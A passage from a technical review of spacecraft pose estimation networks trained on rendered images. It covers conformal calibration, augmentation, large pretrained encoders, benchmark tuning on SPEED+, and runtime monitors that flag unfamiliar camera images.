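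| Sunlamp | 70% | 1.5% | 72.4% | 26.0% |

Lowering the target from 80% to 70% reduces silent failures on sunlamp without improving the regions. The lower target gives smaller disks, which are more often inconsistent with each other and leave the set empty.

If the spacecraft discarded every image with an empty pose set and used the rest, it would keep 84.1% of sunlamp images at the 90% target, and the pose set would be wrong for about 22% of those (18.1/84.1). At the 70% target, it would keep 27.5% of sunlamp images, and the set would be wrong for about 95% of those.

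Many of these failures are probably near misses. In the two photographs for which Chenni and colleagues give disk sizes, the median radius at the 70% target was below 4 pixels, so a small keypoint error was enough to put the true pose outside the set. They also computed a single pose for each image by averaging poses sampled from the disks. At the 70% target, the average pose score of these single poses was only 0.081 on lightbox and 0.103 on sunlamp. So in a silent failure the stated uncertainty is too small, but the pose itself may be fairly accurate. They do not report the pose errors for the silent failures alone, which an engineer would need to judge the danger.

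### Why the two studies differ at 90%

Chenni and colleagues measured 66% coverage on sunlamp at the same 90% target, while Dolgov measured 9 to 15% for the networks with a trained last stage. One cause of the difference is accuracy. Dolgov's networks had average rotation errors of 57 to 67 degrees on lightbox and 84 to 88 degrees on sunlamp, far outside cones of about 30 degrees. Chenni and colleagues' network was usually accurate to within a few degrees, so a modest region could still contain the true pose.

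The thresholds also differ. Chenni and colleagues score each image by its worst keypoint, so a few bad keypoints among the calibration images can raise the threshold considerably. In their two examples, the median disk radius was about 11 pixels at the 90% target, compared with less than 4 at 70%. The wider disks allowed for much of the extra error on photographs. At the 95% target, calibration on renderings gave coverage above the target, with 96.6% on lightbox and 96.8% on sunlamp. The results at the 90% and 95% targets therefore depend heavily on a few difficult renderings. At the 80% and 70% targets, coverage was about as poor as in Dolgov's study.

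Unlike Dolgov's cones, the disks can also widen when the network's confidence falls. The loss of coverage shows that confidence did not fall enough to make up for the larger errors, but it may have fallen somewhat. Nobody has yet calibrated both kinds of region on the same network, so it is unclear how much each of these differences matters.

Other work suggests that a score can give a useful warning even when its numerical value is unreliable. *Event-RGB Fusion for Spacecraft Pose Estimation Under Harsh Lighting* (2025) combines an ordinary camera with an event camera, which records changes in brightness at each pixel instead of whole frames. Its uncertainty measure tracked both the pose errors and the periods of harsh light and slow motion. It still marked the difficult periods in a sequence where the method estimated poses badly, so the paper proposes using it to alert ground operators.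 Such a score can show which images deserve less weight, but a filter also needs the expected error in degrees or metres.

### Calibration on translated images

Without labelled photographs from orbit, engineers need another way to correct the calibration. *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) describes an existing version of conformal prediction that uses the frequency weights for covariate shift, but Dolgov notes that renderings and photographs barely overlap, which rules that version out here. Adaptive conformal inference adjusts the regions according to whether recent ones contained the true answer, but a spacecraft in orbit has no true poses to check against.

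Chenni and colleagues instead used image translation models to change how the calibration renderings look. These models can darken a satellite's panels or add glare without changing the correct label, because pose depends on the satellite's geometry. Competition teams had used such models to create training images, but Chenni and colleagues used them only for calibration and left the pose network unchanged.

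One of their models, CycleGAN, learns from renderings and photographs that don't need to be paired. One network, G, makes a rendering x look like a photograph, and another, F, turns it back. Part of the training loss penalises the difference between F(G(x)) and x, which encourages G to preserve the content of the image. Their other model, DUNIT, also detects the satellite and translates it separately from the background. They trained a separate version of each model for lightbox and sunlamp, translated the calibration renderings, and computed the error scores with the original labels.

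CycleGAN gave these results:

| Images | Target coverage | Actual coverage | Empty set | Silent failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lightbox | 90% | 93.6% | 3.5% | 2.9% |
| Lightbox | 80% | 92.8% | 5.0% | 2.2% |
| Lightbox | 70% | 92.1% | 6.5% | 1.3% |
| Sunlamp | 90% | 92.9% | 4.2% | 2.9% |
| Sunlamp | 80% | 91.3% | 6.1% | 2.6% |
| Sunlamp | 70% | 87.9% | 9.0% | 3.1% |

DUNIT's coverage was within 0.5 percentage points of these figures. Silent failures were at most 3.3% across both models and all three targets, compared with up to 43.5% when the calibration images were plain renderings.

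A simple bound explains why the translated images need not be perfect. Let P be the distribution of error scores on translated images and Q the distribution on photographs. Then

coverage on photographs ≥ 1 − α − TV(P, Q)

On translated images, the score is at most τ with probability at least 1 − α. This probability can be lower on photographs, but the total variation distance between the two image distributions limits how much lower.

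Barber and colleagues prove a more general bound, which also allows for dependence between images. The bound needs only the distance between scores, which never exceeds the distance measured on the full data. A bound based on the distance between the images themselves would be useless, because that distance is probably close to 1. With the score-based bound, translated images only have to produce a similar distribution of network errors, even if a person could easily recognise them as artificial.

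The coverage results also give a minimum distance between the calibration and test scores. At the 70% target, calibration on plain renderings lost about 60 percentage points of coverage on lightbox, so those two sets of scores must be at least about 0.6 apart. After translation, coverage was 92.1%, about 22 points above the target, so the distance was still at least about 0.22. The bound alone would allow a distance of 0.22 to reduce coverage to 48%. Coverage exceeded the target instead because the thresholds were higher than most photographs required. Chenni and colleagues suggest that the sunlamp translations may contribute to this by saturating parts of the satellite and making some keypoints harder to find. If translation moved an antenna by a few pixels, the original label would be slightly wrong, which would usually raise the score too.

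The bound cannot certify a mission in advance, because measuring Q requires labelled photographs. The good coverage on SPEED+ is an experimental result for one network and one mockup.

### The cost of wider regions

Translation restores coverage by making the regions larger. In the two example photographs, the median disk radius at the 90% target rose from about 11 pixels with plain renderings to between 86 and 111 pixels with CycleGAN. Because the method samples poses from these wider disks, the average pose also became less accurate. Its median position error rose from 2.6 to 11.8 centimetres on lightbox and from 4.2 to 11.8 on sunlamp.

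A lower target reduces this loss of accuracy. With a 70% target, CycleGAN's median position errors were 3.3 centimetres on lightbox and 4.9 on sunlamp, while actual coverage was still 92.1% and 87.9%. Chenni and colleagues therefore favour a moderate target. But an engineer can only know that a 70% target gives about 90% coverage by testing on labelled photographs, so the same target could be unsafe for another satellite.

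Raising the target from 90% to 95% barely increased coverage with CycleGAN, which reached 94.5% on lightbox and 93.7% on sunlamp, slightly below the new target. Chenni and colleagues infer that the network fails severely on a small share of photographs, whose scores exceed every threshold they tried. Catching those cases may require a monitor that checks the image itself.

The translation models also need unlabelled photographs of the conditions the spacecraft will meet. Chenni and colleagues trained theirs on photographs from the same sets they used for testing, which they acknowledge is favourable. Before a real mission, engineers might photograph a mockup in a ground facility. If those photographs lacked a kind of glare that later occurred in orbit, the regions could again be too small.

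## Making training images more varied before launch

Engineers who have no photographs of the target in orbit can prepare a network for unfamiliar lighting by varying the rendered images they train it on. Domain randomisation randomly changes lighting, materials and other details so widely that a real photograph may fall within the range of the training images.

The two-weight example shows why this can work. Suppose again that width and brightness each equal the distance plus an independent error of variance σ². Training then settles near 0.5 for each weight, and a flare that adds 4 to the brightness causes an error of 2. Now suppose engineers randomly brighten and darken the renderings, so that the error in brightness has ten times the variance. If the distances vary much more than these errors, the best weights still add up to nearly 1, and the weight on brightness is

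σ² / (σ² + 10σ²) = 1/11 ≈ 0.09

The same flare now causes an error of only 0.36. However, the average squared error on ordinary renderings rises from 0.50σ² to 0.83σ² because the network makes less use of brightness, which was informative there. Randomising brightness also does not protect against errors in width. If glow makes the satellite look wider than it is, the distance estimate will be wrong by nearly the full amount.

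### Randomising the scene

Engineers can randomise the 3D scene before rendering it, or alter the finished image. In *Domain randomisation and CNN-based keypoint-regressing pose initialisation for relative navigation*, Kajak, Maddock and colleagues (2023) mainly randomised the scene. Their target was a six-sided satellite that the German Aerospace Center (DLR) has a mockup of. In Blender, they varied the colour and roughness of the foil and solar panels, the strength of the sunlight and the camera exposure, and mixed abstract patterns into the surfaces and the background.

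They trained a keypoint network on 15,000 such images and tested it on 3,346 laboratory photographs and on renderings of the same poses. Because six orientations of this satellite look nearly alike, they measured each error from the closest of the six. The network's error was within 30 degrees on all of the renderings but only 72% of the photographs. In those cases, its average error was 1.8 degrees on photographs and 1.1 on renderings.

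In many of the failures, the network judged the satellite to be facing the opposite way when strong reflections hid details of its docking side. The camera had overexposed the images, leaving about 40% of the satellite's pixels near maximum brightness. The test renderings covered a wider range of average brightness than the photographs, but none of them caused this error. Varying the overall brightness had evidently not prepared the network for intense local reflections.

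Kajak and colleagues point out that automatic exposure might have prevented many of these failures. They did not use the photographs to test a network trained without randomisation, so their experiment does not show how much randomisation helped.

### What each augmentation can cover

Different kinds of augmentation, applied to the finished rendering, suit different shifts:

| Augmentation | What it changes | Shift it can cover |
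|---|---|---|
| Brightness, contrast, gamma | The brightness scale of the whole image | Exposure and soft lighting |
| Blur and noise | Fine detail | Poor focus and sensor noise |
| Random erasing | Blanks out patches | Parts lost in shadow |
| Sun flare, local exposure | Adds bright areas | Glare and saturation |
| Style or texture | Surface appearance | Foil and paint unlike the 3D model's |

The first four rows are photometric changes or simple imitations of camera effects. Style augmentation gives each rendering a random style while keeping its shapes, using a second network built to redraw pictures in the styles of different paintings. It addresses the dependence on texture that Geirhos and colleagues described.

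Legrand, Detry and De Vleeschouwer (2024), in *Domain Generalization for In-Orbit 6D Pose Estimation*, alternated style transfer with a method that takes less computation. This method uses the Fourier transform to break an image into waves, then adds noise to the strength of the waves but leaves their phases unchanged. The phases contain most of the information about where edges lie, so the satellite kept its shape while the appearance of its surfaces changed.

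None of these methods simulates how light bounces between parts of the satellite. An erased rectangle hides a corner much as a shadow would, but it doesn't create a false edge where an antenna's shadow would fall. Augmentation also can't correct a 3D model that lacks an antenna.

Legrand and colleagues trained the same keypoint network with different augmentations and measured its average rotation error on the SPEED+ photographs:

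| Augmentation in training | Lightbox | Sunlamp |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.7° | 106.3° |
| Noise only | 18.8° | 87.4° |
| Brightness and contrast only | 18.3° | 79.9° |
| Random erasing only | 14.2° | 74.2° |
| Texture only | 9.3° | 26.9° |
| All five kinds | 4.3° | 6.9° |
| All except texture | 4.7° | 12.4° |
| All except local exposure | 4.8° | 12.0° |

Changing the texture was the most useful single step on lightbox, and it worked far better on sunlamp than adding noise, changing the brightness or erasing parts of the image. Local exposure brightens the image around randomly chosen points, producing marks that Legrand and colleagues consider close to those in sunlamp images. Leaving out local exposure raised the sunlamp error by 73% but the lightbox error by only 10%.

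Their results for local exposure on its own are less reliable. They report a sunlamp rotation error of 35.5 degrees, a position error of 2.3 metres and a pose score of 1.82. But those two errors would give a score of only about 1.55 even if every target were at the shortest distance in the set, so at least one of the figures must be wrong.

The benefits of different augmentations overlap. The three stronger kinds in the 2024 study by Park and D'Amico were style augmentation, random filters, and DeepAugment, which passes the image through a deliberately perturbed network. Style augmentation alone lowered the sunlamp error from 13.2 to 9.8 degrees. Random filters and DeepAugment together lowered it to 9.2 degrees, and all three lowered it to 8.5. On the flight images, style augmentation alone lowered the error to 2.4 degrees, nearly as low as all three together.

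### Multi-task training and SPNv2

Multi-task training leaves the images as they are and asks more of the network. Park and D'Amico (2022), in *Robust multi-task learning and online refinement for spacecraft pose estimation*, trained SPNv2 to minimise the sum of the losses from its three heads:

L = L(direct pose) + L(keypoints) + L(outline)

Training the network on three tasks at once discourages some shortcuts, because the satellite's shape helps with all three, but it does not prepare the network for any particular kind of light. If the renderer draws every panel too smoothly, the extra heads learn from the same smooth panels.

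With the keypoint head alone, SPNv2's average rotation error was 10.1 degrees on lightbox and 16.0 on sunlamp. Adding the direct pose head reduced these errors to 7.6 and 14.8 degrees, and then adding the outline head reduced them to 6.4 and 10.9. The keypoint-only network trained for half as many epochs, so the first reduction may partly reflect longer training. Similarly, when Legrand and colleagues trained their network to outline the satellite and each of its six faces, its errors fell from 7.4 to 4.3 degrees on lightbox and from 12.9 to 6.9 on sunlamp. The extra tasks are needed only in training, so they add no computation in flight.

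SPNv2 also relied heavily on augmentation. With only brightness, blur and noise augmentation, its errors were 21.0 and 60.5 degrees. Adding random erasing raised the sunlamp error to 74.3 degrees, although erasing had helped when Legrand and colleagues used it alone. Adding artificial sun flare then lowered the errors to 8.6 and 27.0 degrees, and adding style augmentation lowered them to 6.4 and 10.9. Because Park and D'Amico added the methods in one fixed order, these figures do not isolate each method's effect.

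### Augmentation that helped in one kind of light

Dolgov's experiment shows that augmentation can help under one lamp and make no clear difference under another. The augmentation combined random brightness, contrast and gamma with blur, noise, erased patches and a soft bright blob meant to imitate glare. These are the changes in rotation error that it caused, in radians, for each of three random seeds:

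| Backbone | Test set | Seed 42 | Seed 43 | Seed 44 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last stage trained | Lightbox | −0.183 | −0.185 | −0.170 |
| Last stage trained | Sunlamp | +0.116 | −0.265 | −0.047 |
| Frozen | Lightbox | −0.029 | −0.012 | −0.117 |
| Frozen | Sunlamp | −0.128 | −0.069 | −0.132 |

When the last stage of the backbone was trained along with the head, augmentation lowered the lightbox error on every seed, from an average of 1.17 radians to 0.99. The error on renderings hardly changed. The average sunlamp error fell from 1.53 to 1.47 radians, but one seed got worse, and the differences between seeds were larger than the average gain. In two of the three augmented runs, the sunlamp position error was about 40% of the distance, slightly worse than the 37% from always guessing the same position.

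With a frozen backbone, performance improved more on sunlamp images than on lightbox images for every seed. Error on renderings rose by 0.13 to 0.17 radians, a trade-off like the one in the two-weight example.

Dolgov attributes the difference to the kind of light the augmentation imitates. Changes in brightness and a soft blob vary the light smoothly, which resembles light from the lightbox panels but not from the sunlamp. When the last stage is trained, its filters and normalisation statistics adjust to the augmented renderings, so the features themselves become tuned to soft light. When the backbone is frozen, its features don't change, and the augmentation affects only the head.

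The image statistics give this account mixed support. The brightness histogram of the augmented renderings is closer to lightbox's (a total variation distance of 0.63) than to sunlamp's (0.80). However, the plain renderings were already closer to lightbox, and augmentation reduced the distance by only 0.05 for lightbox and 0.03 for sunlamp. Augmentation also raised the share of clipped pixels to 1.96%, which is much closer to sunlamp's share than to lightbox's.

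Dolgov had also expected the blur, noise and glare blob to hurt performance on sunlamp, because they work against the sharp, bright structure of its images. An ablation, which removes parts of a method to see what each contributes, did not confirm this. Removing blur and noise changed the sunlamp error by −0.18, +0.01 and −0.12 radians on the three seeds. Removing the blob as well gave changes of −0.20, +0.08 and −0.05 radians. Repeating one of the original runs on the new hardware changed its error by −0.14 radians, so the ablation could not distinguish such effects from chance.

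Legrand and colleagues' result with local exposure fits the broader idea better. That augmentation resembles sunlamp glare, and it helped mostly on sunlamp.

### Large pretrained encoders

The best current results on SPEED+ come from adapting a much larger network, Meta's DINOv3, which learned general visual features from unlabeled images. The paper that introduced it, *DINOv3* (2025), used it as the basis for systems that detect objects, divide images into regions and estimate depth.

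In *Vision Foundation Models with Synthetic-Only Training for Monocular Spacecraft Pose Estimation*, Church and Nikolian (2026) adapted DINOv3 to the Tango spacecraft using only SPEED+ renderings. They used DINOv3 as the encoder, which extracts features, and trained a new head to predict heatmaps for eleven keypoints. A PnP solver then computed the pose.

They did not retrain the encoder's own weights. Their main method, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, adds a small correction to certain weight matrices:

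W′ = W + s·B·A

W is an original matrix and stays fixed, and s is a constant. If W has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, it holds a million numbers. With a rank of 16, B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, so training adjusts only 32,000 numbers. A higher rank allows more varied corrections. Across the reported runs, the additions came to about 0.5 to 3% of the encoder's weights.

These are their average rotation errors, with the share of images on which the error exceeded 30 degrees:

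| Encoder | Passes per image | Lightbox | Sunlamp | Over 30°, lightbox / sunlamp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 million weights, all trained | 1 | 3.60° | 5.19° | 1.5% / 2.1% |
| 303 million, rank 16 | 1 | 1.90° | 2.26° | 0.43% / 0.47% |
| 840 million, rank 16 | 1 | 1.34° | 1.84° | 0.13% / 0.21% |
| 303 million, rank 64 | 1 | 1.46° | 1.94° | 0.19% / 0.32% |
| 840 million, rank 64 | 1 | 1.41° | 1.77° | 0.19% / 0.29% |
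| 840 million, rank 64, combined | 12 | 1.17° | 1.56° | 0.10% / 0.21% |

The combined version in the last row uses three networks trained with different seeds. Each processes the image four times, rotated by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees. Software then rotates the heatmaps back and averages them, giving more weight to those with higher peaks. A single network with the same four rotations had an average error of 1.20 degrees on lightbox and 1.67 on sunlamp, so most of the benefit doesn't require three networks.

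Accuracy was still improving at 840 million weights, but the size of the gain depended on the rank. At rank 16, enlarging the encoder from 303 to 840 million weights cut the lightbox error by 29% and the sunlamp error by 19%. At rank 64, it cut them by only 3% and 9%, and the share of large errors hardly changed. Part of the gain at rank 16 may therefore have arisen because that rank limited how much the smaller encoder could adapt. The larger encoder also used a lower learning rate at rank 64, which complicates the comparison.

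The large pretrained encoder still needed further training. With its 303 million weights frozen, the errors were 15.5 and 24.5 degrees, much worse than those of the fully trained small network. Dolgov's networks also did much better on photographs when part of the backbone was also trained.

Church and Nikolian also timed the largest encoder on a Jetson Orin NX, a compact NVIDIA computer from a product family that flew in orbit in 2026. One pass took 134 milliseconds while the board drew 32 watts, and a batch of four rotations took 502 milliseconds. When the board drew 10.8 watts, the times rose to 420 milliseconds and 1.6 seconds. They did not time all twelve passes, but running them as three batches of four would take about 1.5 seconds at the higher power and 4.9 seconds at the lower.

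Park and D'Amico's reference mission updated its navigation every two seconds. A single pass takes well under two seconds, even at low power. The times exclude cropping and pose solving, and nobody tested the computer under radiation or realistic temperatures for this study.

### The case for scale and variety

On SPEED+, training on renderings alone has overtaken methods that use the photographs. The 2021 competition winners trained on the unlabelled test images and reached 3.2 degrees on lightbox and 2.7 on sunlamp. Synthetic-only networks have improved much further:

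| Network | Year | Lightbox | Sunlamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPNv2, large version | 2022 | 8.0° | 10.4° |
| EagerNet | 2023 | 1.75° | 2.66° |
| Legrand and colleagues | 2024 | 4.3° | 6.9° |
| SPNv3, three large networks combined | 2024 | 2.0° | 3.4° |
| Church and Nikolian, combined | 2026 | 1.17° | 1.56° |

SPNv3 is Park and D'Amico's successor to SPNv2. EagerNet, by Ulmer and colleagues, estimates which point on the satellite's surface each pixel shows, then refines several candidate poses.

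Church and Nikolian's combined network has a median position error of 2.5 centimetres on lightbox and 3.4 on sunlamp, at distances of 2.5 to 9.6 metres. Its pose scores are 0.027 and 0.038, respectively. These results are strong evidence that a network can be accurate on real photographs without real training images. If larger encoders and more varied renderings keep lowering the error, the remaining gap might become too small to matter.

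The comparison is not entirely even, because Church and Nikolian, like Park and D'Amico with SPNv3, gave their models the correct crop around the satellite, while EagerNet and the competition entries had to find it.

### Tuning to the benchmark

SPEED+ has no separate set of photographs for making design decisions. Church and Nikolian followed common practice and used the lightbox and sunlamp sets both to compare settings and to report results. Park and D'Amico compared encoders, pretraining, image resolution and augmentation on the same two sets. They note that some of EagerNet's augmentations specifically targeted these images. An organiser posting as marcusm on ESA's competition site announced in *Conclusion of SPEED+ post-mortem* that the labels for both sets would become public, which lets anyone score as many versions of a model as they like.

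Luck in choosing the best version probably explains little of the progress. Church and Nikolian's sunlamp errors varied between seeds with a standard deviation of up to 0.16 degrees. The best of twenty equally good versions would typically beat their average by about 1.9 standard deviations, or 0.3 degrees, which is well below the 1.1-degree improvement over EagerNet on sunlamp.

As a check, Church and Nikolian chose the number of networks and rotations using only the even-numbered photographs, then tested on the odd-numbered ones. The errors were 1.22 and 1.52 degrees, close to the results on the full sets. But the check covered only settings applied after training. Both halves also show the same mockup under the same lamps, so the check cannot detect a design that suits this laboratory better than others.

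Researchers could arrive at such a design without training on a single photograph if they spent years keeping whatever worked on lightbox and sunlamp. Dolgov avoided this problem by using only renderings to choose networks, but those networks were too weak to show how well a good one would perform. Kajak and colleagues used no information about their photographs in training, and more than a quarter of their estimates failed. Their network is older than DINOv3 and their images were overexposed, so their failure rate doesn't predict how often DINOv3 would fail.

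### The worst errors

The combined network was off by more than 30 degrees on 13 of the 9,531 photographs. These were often nearly black or saturated with glare, and all three networks failed on one image in each set. Many of the failures were mirrored poses, which are plausible because Tango is nearly symmetrical.

For the 840-million-weight network at rank 16, about six failed sunlamp images raised the average error from 1.52 to 1.84 degrees, so those six must have been wrong by about 150 degrees on average. A range check on the solved distance would catch only one of these flipped poses in each set, because the others put the satellite at a believable distance.

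At a failure rate of 13 in 9,531, an approach with 300 images would contain 0.4 failures on average. That figure assumes lighting like the laboratory's, excluding the worst sunlamp frames, which SPEED+ omits. Because glare and shadows can persist from one image to the next, most approaches may have no failures while others have long runs of them.

### Light and backgrounds outside the two test sets

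All of these scores come from photographs of one mockup under ten lighting arrangements, so they don't directly measure performance with a space station behind the target or with flare from a different lens.

Augmentation may cover some of those conditions, but existing tests don't show whether it does. SPNv2 and SPNv3 were trained with artificial flare only inside the box around the satellite. Flare elsewhere in the frame could cause errors in the software that finds the box, and tests that supply the correct crop would not detect them.

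The flight images provide some evidence from outside the laboratory. The smaller version of SPNv2 had an average error of 5.2 degrees on them and the larger version 9.0, compared with about 2 for the best later networks. Church and Nikolian did not report results on the flight images.

Park and D'Amico acknowledge that domain randomisation makes it difficult to give any assurance that a network will work on images taken in space. Engineers choose the range of random changes without knowing which conditions in orbit will fall outside it. A stronger test would use a new mockup, camera and set of lamps, chosen only after the network was final.

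## Detecting unfamiliar images in flight and responding to them

An image taken in flight may mislead the network no matter how varied the training images were. A runtime monitor checks images or estimates during the mission and flags those the spacecraft should not trust. It improves safety only if its alarms coincide with large errors and the spacecraft has a safe way to respond.

### What a monitor can look for

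*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) sorts monitors by which of three problems they detect. An image may fall outside the operational design domain, for example because the Sun is in the frame. It may fall within that domain but differ from the training images, perhaps because foil glints in a way the renderer did not reproduce. Or it may resemble the training images but still lead the model to a wrong answer, such as a mirrored pose.

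A monitor for each problem was tested on a network that finds the runway in pictures from a landing aircraft. The network, trained on 6,410 synthetic images, made an error on 20.2% of the 2,212 others used to test it.

The design-domain monitor used other sensors to check whether the aircraft's position and attitude were within the permitted approach cone. The training-distribution monitor measured each image's brightness, saturation, entropy (how varied the pixel values are) and amount of edges, and rejected the image if any value was extreme compared with the training set. The model-error monitor used features from the network's last layer. During training, it enclosed the features of correct detections in boxes, and in use it rejected any detection whose features fell outside them.

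These are the results as percentages of all test images. The last column, calculated from the others, gives the error rate among the images that the monitors accepted:

| Monitors | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct results rejected | Error rate after monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20.2 | 0 | 20.2% |
| Design domain | 4.6 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 19.6% |
| Training distribution | 4.1 | 16.1 | 15.0 | 19.9% |
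| Model error | 4.0 | 16.2 | 6.6 | 18.1% |
| Design domain and model error | 7.4 | 12.7 | 20.3 | 17.6% |
| All three | 9.7 | 10.5 | 31.1 | 17.7% |

Together, the monitors caught about half the errors but discarded 41% of the images, and the remaining images were hardly more reliable than the full set. Adding the training-distribution monitor to the other two removed a further 13% of images. About 18% of these contained errors, and discarding the same number of images at random would have worked as well.

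Dario and colleagues then added blur, fog, noise and excess brightness to the test images. With the mildest noise, the network was wrong on 31.9% of images. The training-distribution monitor rejected all of these, but it rejected 99.8% of the whole set. With a medium level of frosted-glass blur, the monitor rejected 19% of the images. The network was wrong on 31% of the rejected images, compared with 39% of the whole set, so the monitor mostly removed images the network got right.

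The model-error monitor did badly on noisy images. At the highest noise level, the network was wrong on 81.6% of images, but the monitor caught errors on only 4.7%. The monitor uses the network's own features, which the noise also disturbs. Dario and colleagues conclude that these monitors discard too many good results to be used in safety-critical systems.

A similar brightness check on a spacecraft would probably flag most of the SPEED+ photographs, since they differ greatly in brightness from the renderings. Yet the best networks trained only on renderings have average errors below 2 degrees on those photographs. An unfamiliar image doesn't always cause an error, so a monitor should account for how the image affects the estimate.

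A design-domain check also needs information that does not depend on the camera being checked. A spacecraft can work out the Sun's direction from its attitude sensors, but its estimate of the range to the target may come from that camera.

### Measuring what training left undecided

Sketching Curvature for Out-of-Distribution Detection (SCOD) takes a trained network and a new image and produces a single uncertainty score, which measures how firmly the training images determine the network's answer to that image. Sharma, Azizan and Pavone (2021), in *Sketching Curvature for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection for Deep Neural Networks*, designed it to work with any trained network, without retraining.

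Some changes to a network's weights would quickly raise the training loss, while others would hardly affect it. The curvature of the loss shows which are which. SCOD calculates how much the output for a new image would vary if the weights moved in the directions that training left free:

Unc(x) = Tr(F(x) · Σ), where Σ = ½ · (M · F_train + I / (2ε²))⁻¹

F(x) is the Fisher information matrix for image x, which describes how small changes in the weights affect the network's output. F_train is the average of this matrix over the M training images. I is the identity matrix, and ε sets how far the weights could plausibly vary before any training. Σ is large in directions that the training images do not constrain and small in the others. Tr is the trace, the sum of the product's diagonal entries.

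The two-weight network, which estimates distance from width w and brightness b as θ₁·w + θ₂·b, shows how the score works. F(x) depends on how fast the estimate changes with each weight, and those rates are w and b. Width and brightness are equal in every training image, so training determines the sum of the weights but not their difference. For a target at distance 2 without flare, w and b are both 2. The estimate then depends only on the sum of the weights, which training has determined, so the score is close to zero.

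With flare, the pair is (2, 6). The part that depends on the difference between the weights has size (6 − 2)/√2, or about 2.8, so the score is about 2.8² × ε² = 8ε². SCOD would flag this image because other weights that fit the training images equally well would give a different distance.

SCOD cannot detect a mistake that every well-fitting network shares. If glare raised both width and brightness to 6, the network would estimate a distance of 6 instead of 2, and SCOD's score would still be close to zero. Dolgov's separately trained networks all lost a similar amount of accuracy on photographs, so shared mistakes may be common.

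The full calculation is too large for a real network. With ten million weights, Σ would have 100 trillion entries. Sharma and colleagues compress F_train on the ground with a random linear map, a technique called sketching, and keep only its most important directions. Leaving out the others can only raise the score, so any error this introduces overstates how unfamiliar an image is.

In flight, the computer runs the network forwards to get its answer, then backwards once for each output number to find how the weights affect that number. It compares the results with the stored directions. At four bytes per number, storing 100 directions for a network of ten million weights takes about 4 gigabytes, which is a lot for a small satellite.

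Across several tasks, Sharma and colleagues found that SCOD detected unfamiliar inputs at least as well as existing methods, with less computation. Banerjee and colleagues applied SCOD to their satellite pose network, on images with Earth backgrounds, lens flare and up to 10% degraded pixels. They used the scores to choose images for retraining and did not report how many bad estimates an alarm would catch or how often the alarm would be false. SCOD's score is not in degrees or metres, so engineers would still need labelled images to choose a threshold.

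### Testing for gradual change

Some shifts develop over many approaches, for example when dust collects on a lens or paint flakes off a docking target. Each image alone may look too ordinary to raise an alarm. *Online Distribution Shift Detection via Recency Prediction* (Luo, Sinha and colleagues, 2022) detects such changes by testing whether a classifier can tell new images from old ones.

After each approach, the monitor takes one new image and pairs it with an image held back from earlier approaches. A small neural network then predicts which of the two is more recent. If nothing has changed, the order of the images is arbitrary and any prediction has a 50% chance of being right. The monitor keeps a running score:

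M = eˢ / ((1 + e)/2)ⁿ

Here n is the number of predictions so far, S is the number of correct ones, and e is about 2.718. M starts at 1. Each correct prediction multiplies it by 1.46 and each wrong one by 0.54. These factors average 1, so without a shift, the expected value of M after the next prediction equals its current value. A sequence with this property is a martingale.

A non-negative martingale that starts at 1 has at most a 1 in 100 chance of ever reaching 100. An alarm threshold of 100 therefore limits the chance of a false alarm to 1% over a sequence of any length. In 300 simulated runs without a shift, Luo and colleagues had two false alarms.

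This guarantee makes detection slower. Even if every prediction is correct, M takes 13 steps to pass 100. If 80% are correct, it typically takes about 26. If fewer than 62% are correct, M tends to shrink, so the monitor may never detect a subtle shift. After each approach, the classifier trains further on the new image, which helps it recognise changes it had not encountered before.

Luo and colleagues tested the monitor on a simulated aircraft that steered along a runway by camera as day turned to night. The monitor raised an alarm in all 100 trials, after an average of 14.5 evening runs. An older martingale method needed 161 runs on average and missed the change in 34 trials.

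The researchers also tested the monitor on a free-flyer, a robot that floats almost without friction on a granite table and moves using gas thrusters. A network trained on 10,000 images estimated the robot's pose relative to a spacecraft docking target, and a Kalman filter used those estimates to guide the robot to a point 50 centimetres in front of the target. After each run, the researchers stuck another white strip over the target to imitate flaking paint. The monitor raised an alarm at run 21, and the robot first failed to reach its goal at run 30. Two older martingale methods raised no alarm before the failure.

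This result is promising, but it comes from a single sequence of damage. The length of the warning, nine runs, also depends on how quickly the researchers covered the target.

The method suits a vehicle that docks repeatedly or a fleet whose members share their images, but not a craft making its first approach to a dead satellite, because consecutive frames do not count as separate evidence. Luo and colleagues state that they did not design it to trigger a safety response to a sudden event during an approach.

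### Marking flare in the image

Another kind of monitor tries to identify the unusable part of an image. Gallon, Schiemenz and colleagues (2026), in *Onboard-Targeted Segmentation of Straylight in Space Camera Sensors*, trained a compact network to produce a mask that labels each pixel as normal or affected by stray light. The network examines each frame separately because flare can appear and fade quickly, and processing a sequence could require too much computing power.

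There are few labelled images of flare in space, so the team first trained the network on Flare7k++, a public collection of 7,962 images with flares in everyday scenes. They then trained it further, or fine-tuned it, on 800 of their rendered comet images and used another 200 for validation.

These are its results on the comet images before and after fine-tuning:

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
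| Precision: share of marked pixels that are flare | 0.26 | 0.91 |
| Recall: share of flare pixels that the network marks | 0.40 | 0.96 |

Before fine-tuning, about three-quarters of the pixels the monitor marked were not flare. A major cause was that it consistently marked the Sun. Distribution shift had affected the monitor too, and its accuracy could fall again if the flares in orbit differ from the ones pasted onto the comet images. Gallon and colleagues leave tests on real images to future work.

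For navigation, missing a whole flare is worse than misplacing its edge by a few pixels, so the team also counted flares as whole objects. The fine-tuned network found 99% of them, and about 17% of the regions it marked were false alarms. The 99% figure depends on smoothing the label masks. In the original masks, broken rows of pixels had cut some flares into pieces, and the network found only 31% of the objects counted that way. Smoothing joined the pieces, which is reasonable because the gaps came from how the team made the labels.

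### Surprise relative to a predictive model

A monitor can also predict the next camera image and compare it with the actual one. *GPU-Accelerated Astrodynamics World Models for Spacecraft Rendezvous and Proximity Operations* (Eddy, Ward and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system, built at Stanford for a capsule docking with the International Space Station (ISS). The world model is a neural network that learns from recorded flights how motion and camera images change in response to thruster commands.

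The model condenses a short history of images, measured positions and velocities, and commands into an internal summary, then generates possible next states from random noise. The spread of these predictions gives the model's uncertainty. If the real image contains something absent from the prediction, the two differ there, which lowers the score for how normal the scene looks.

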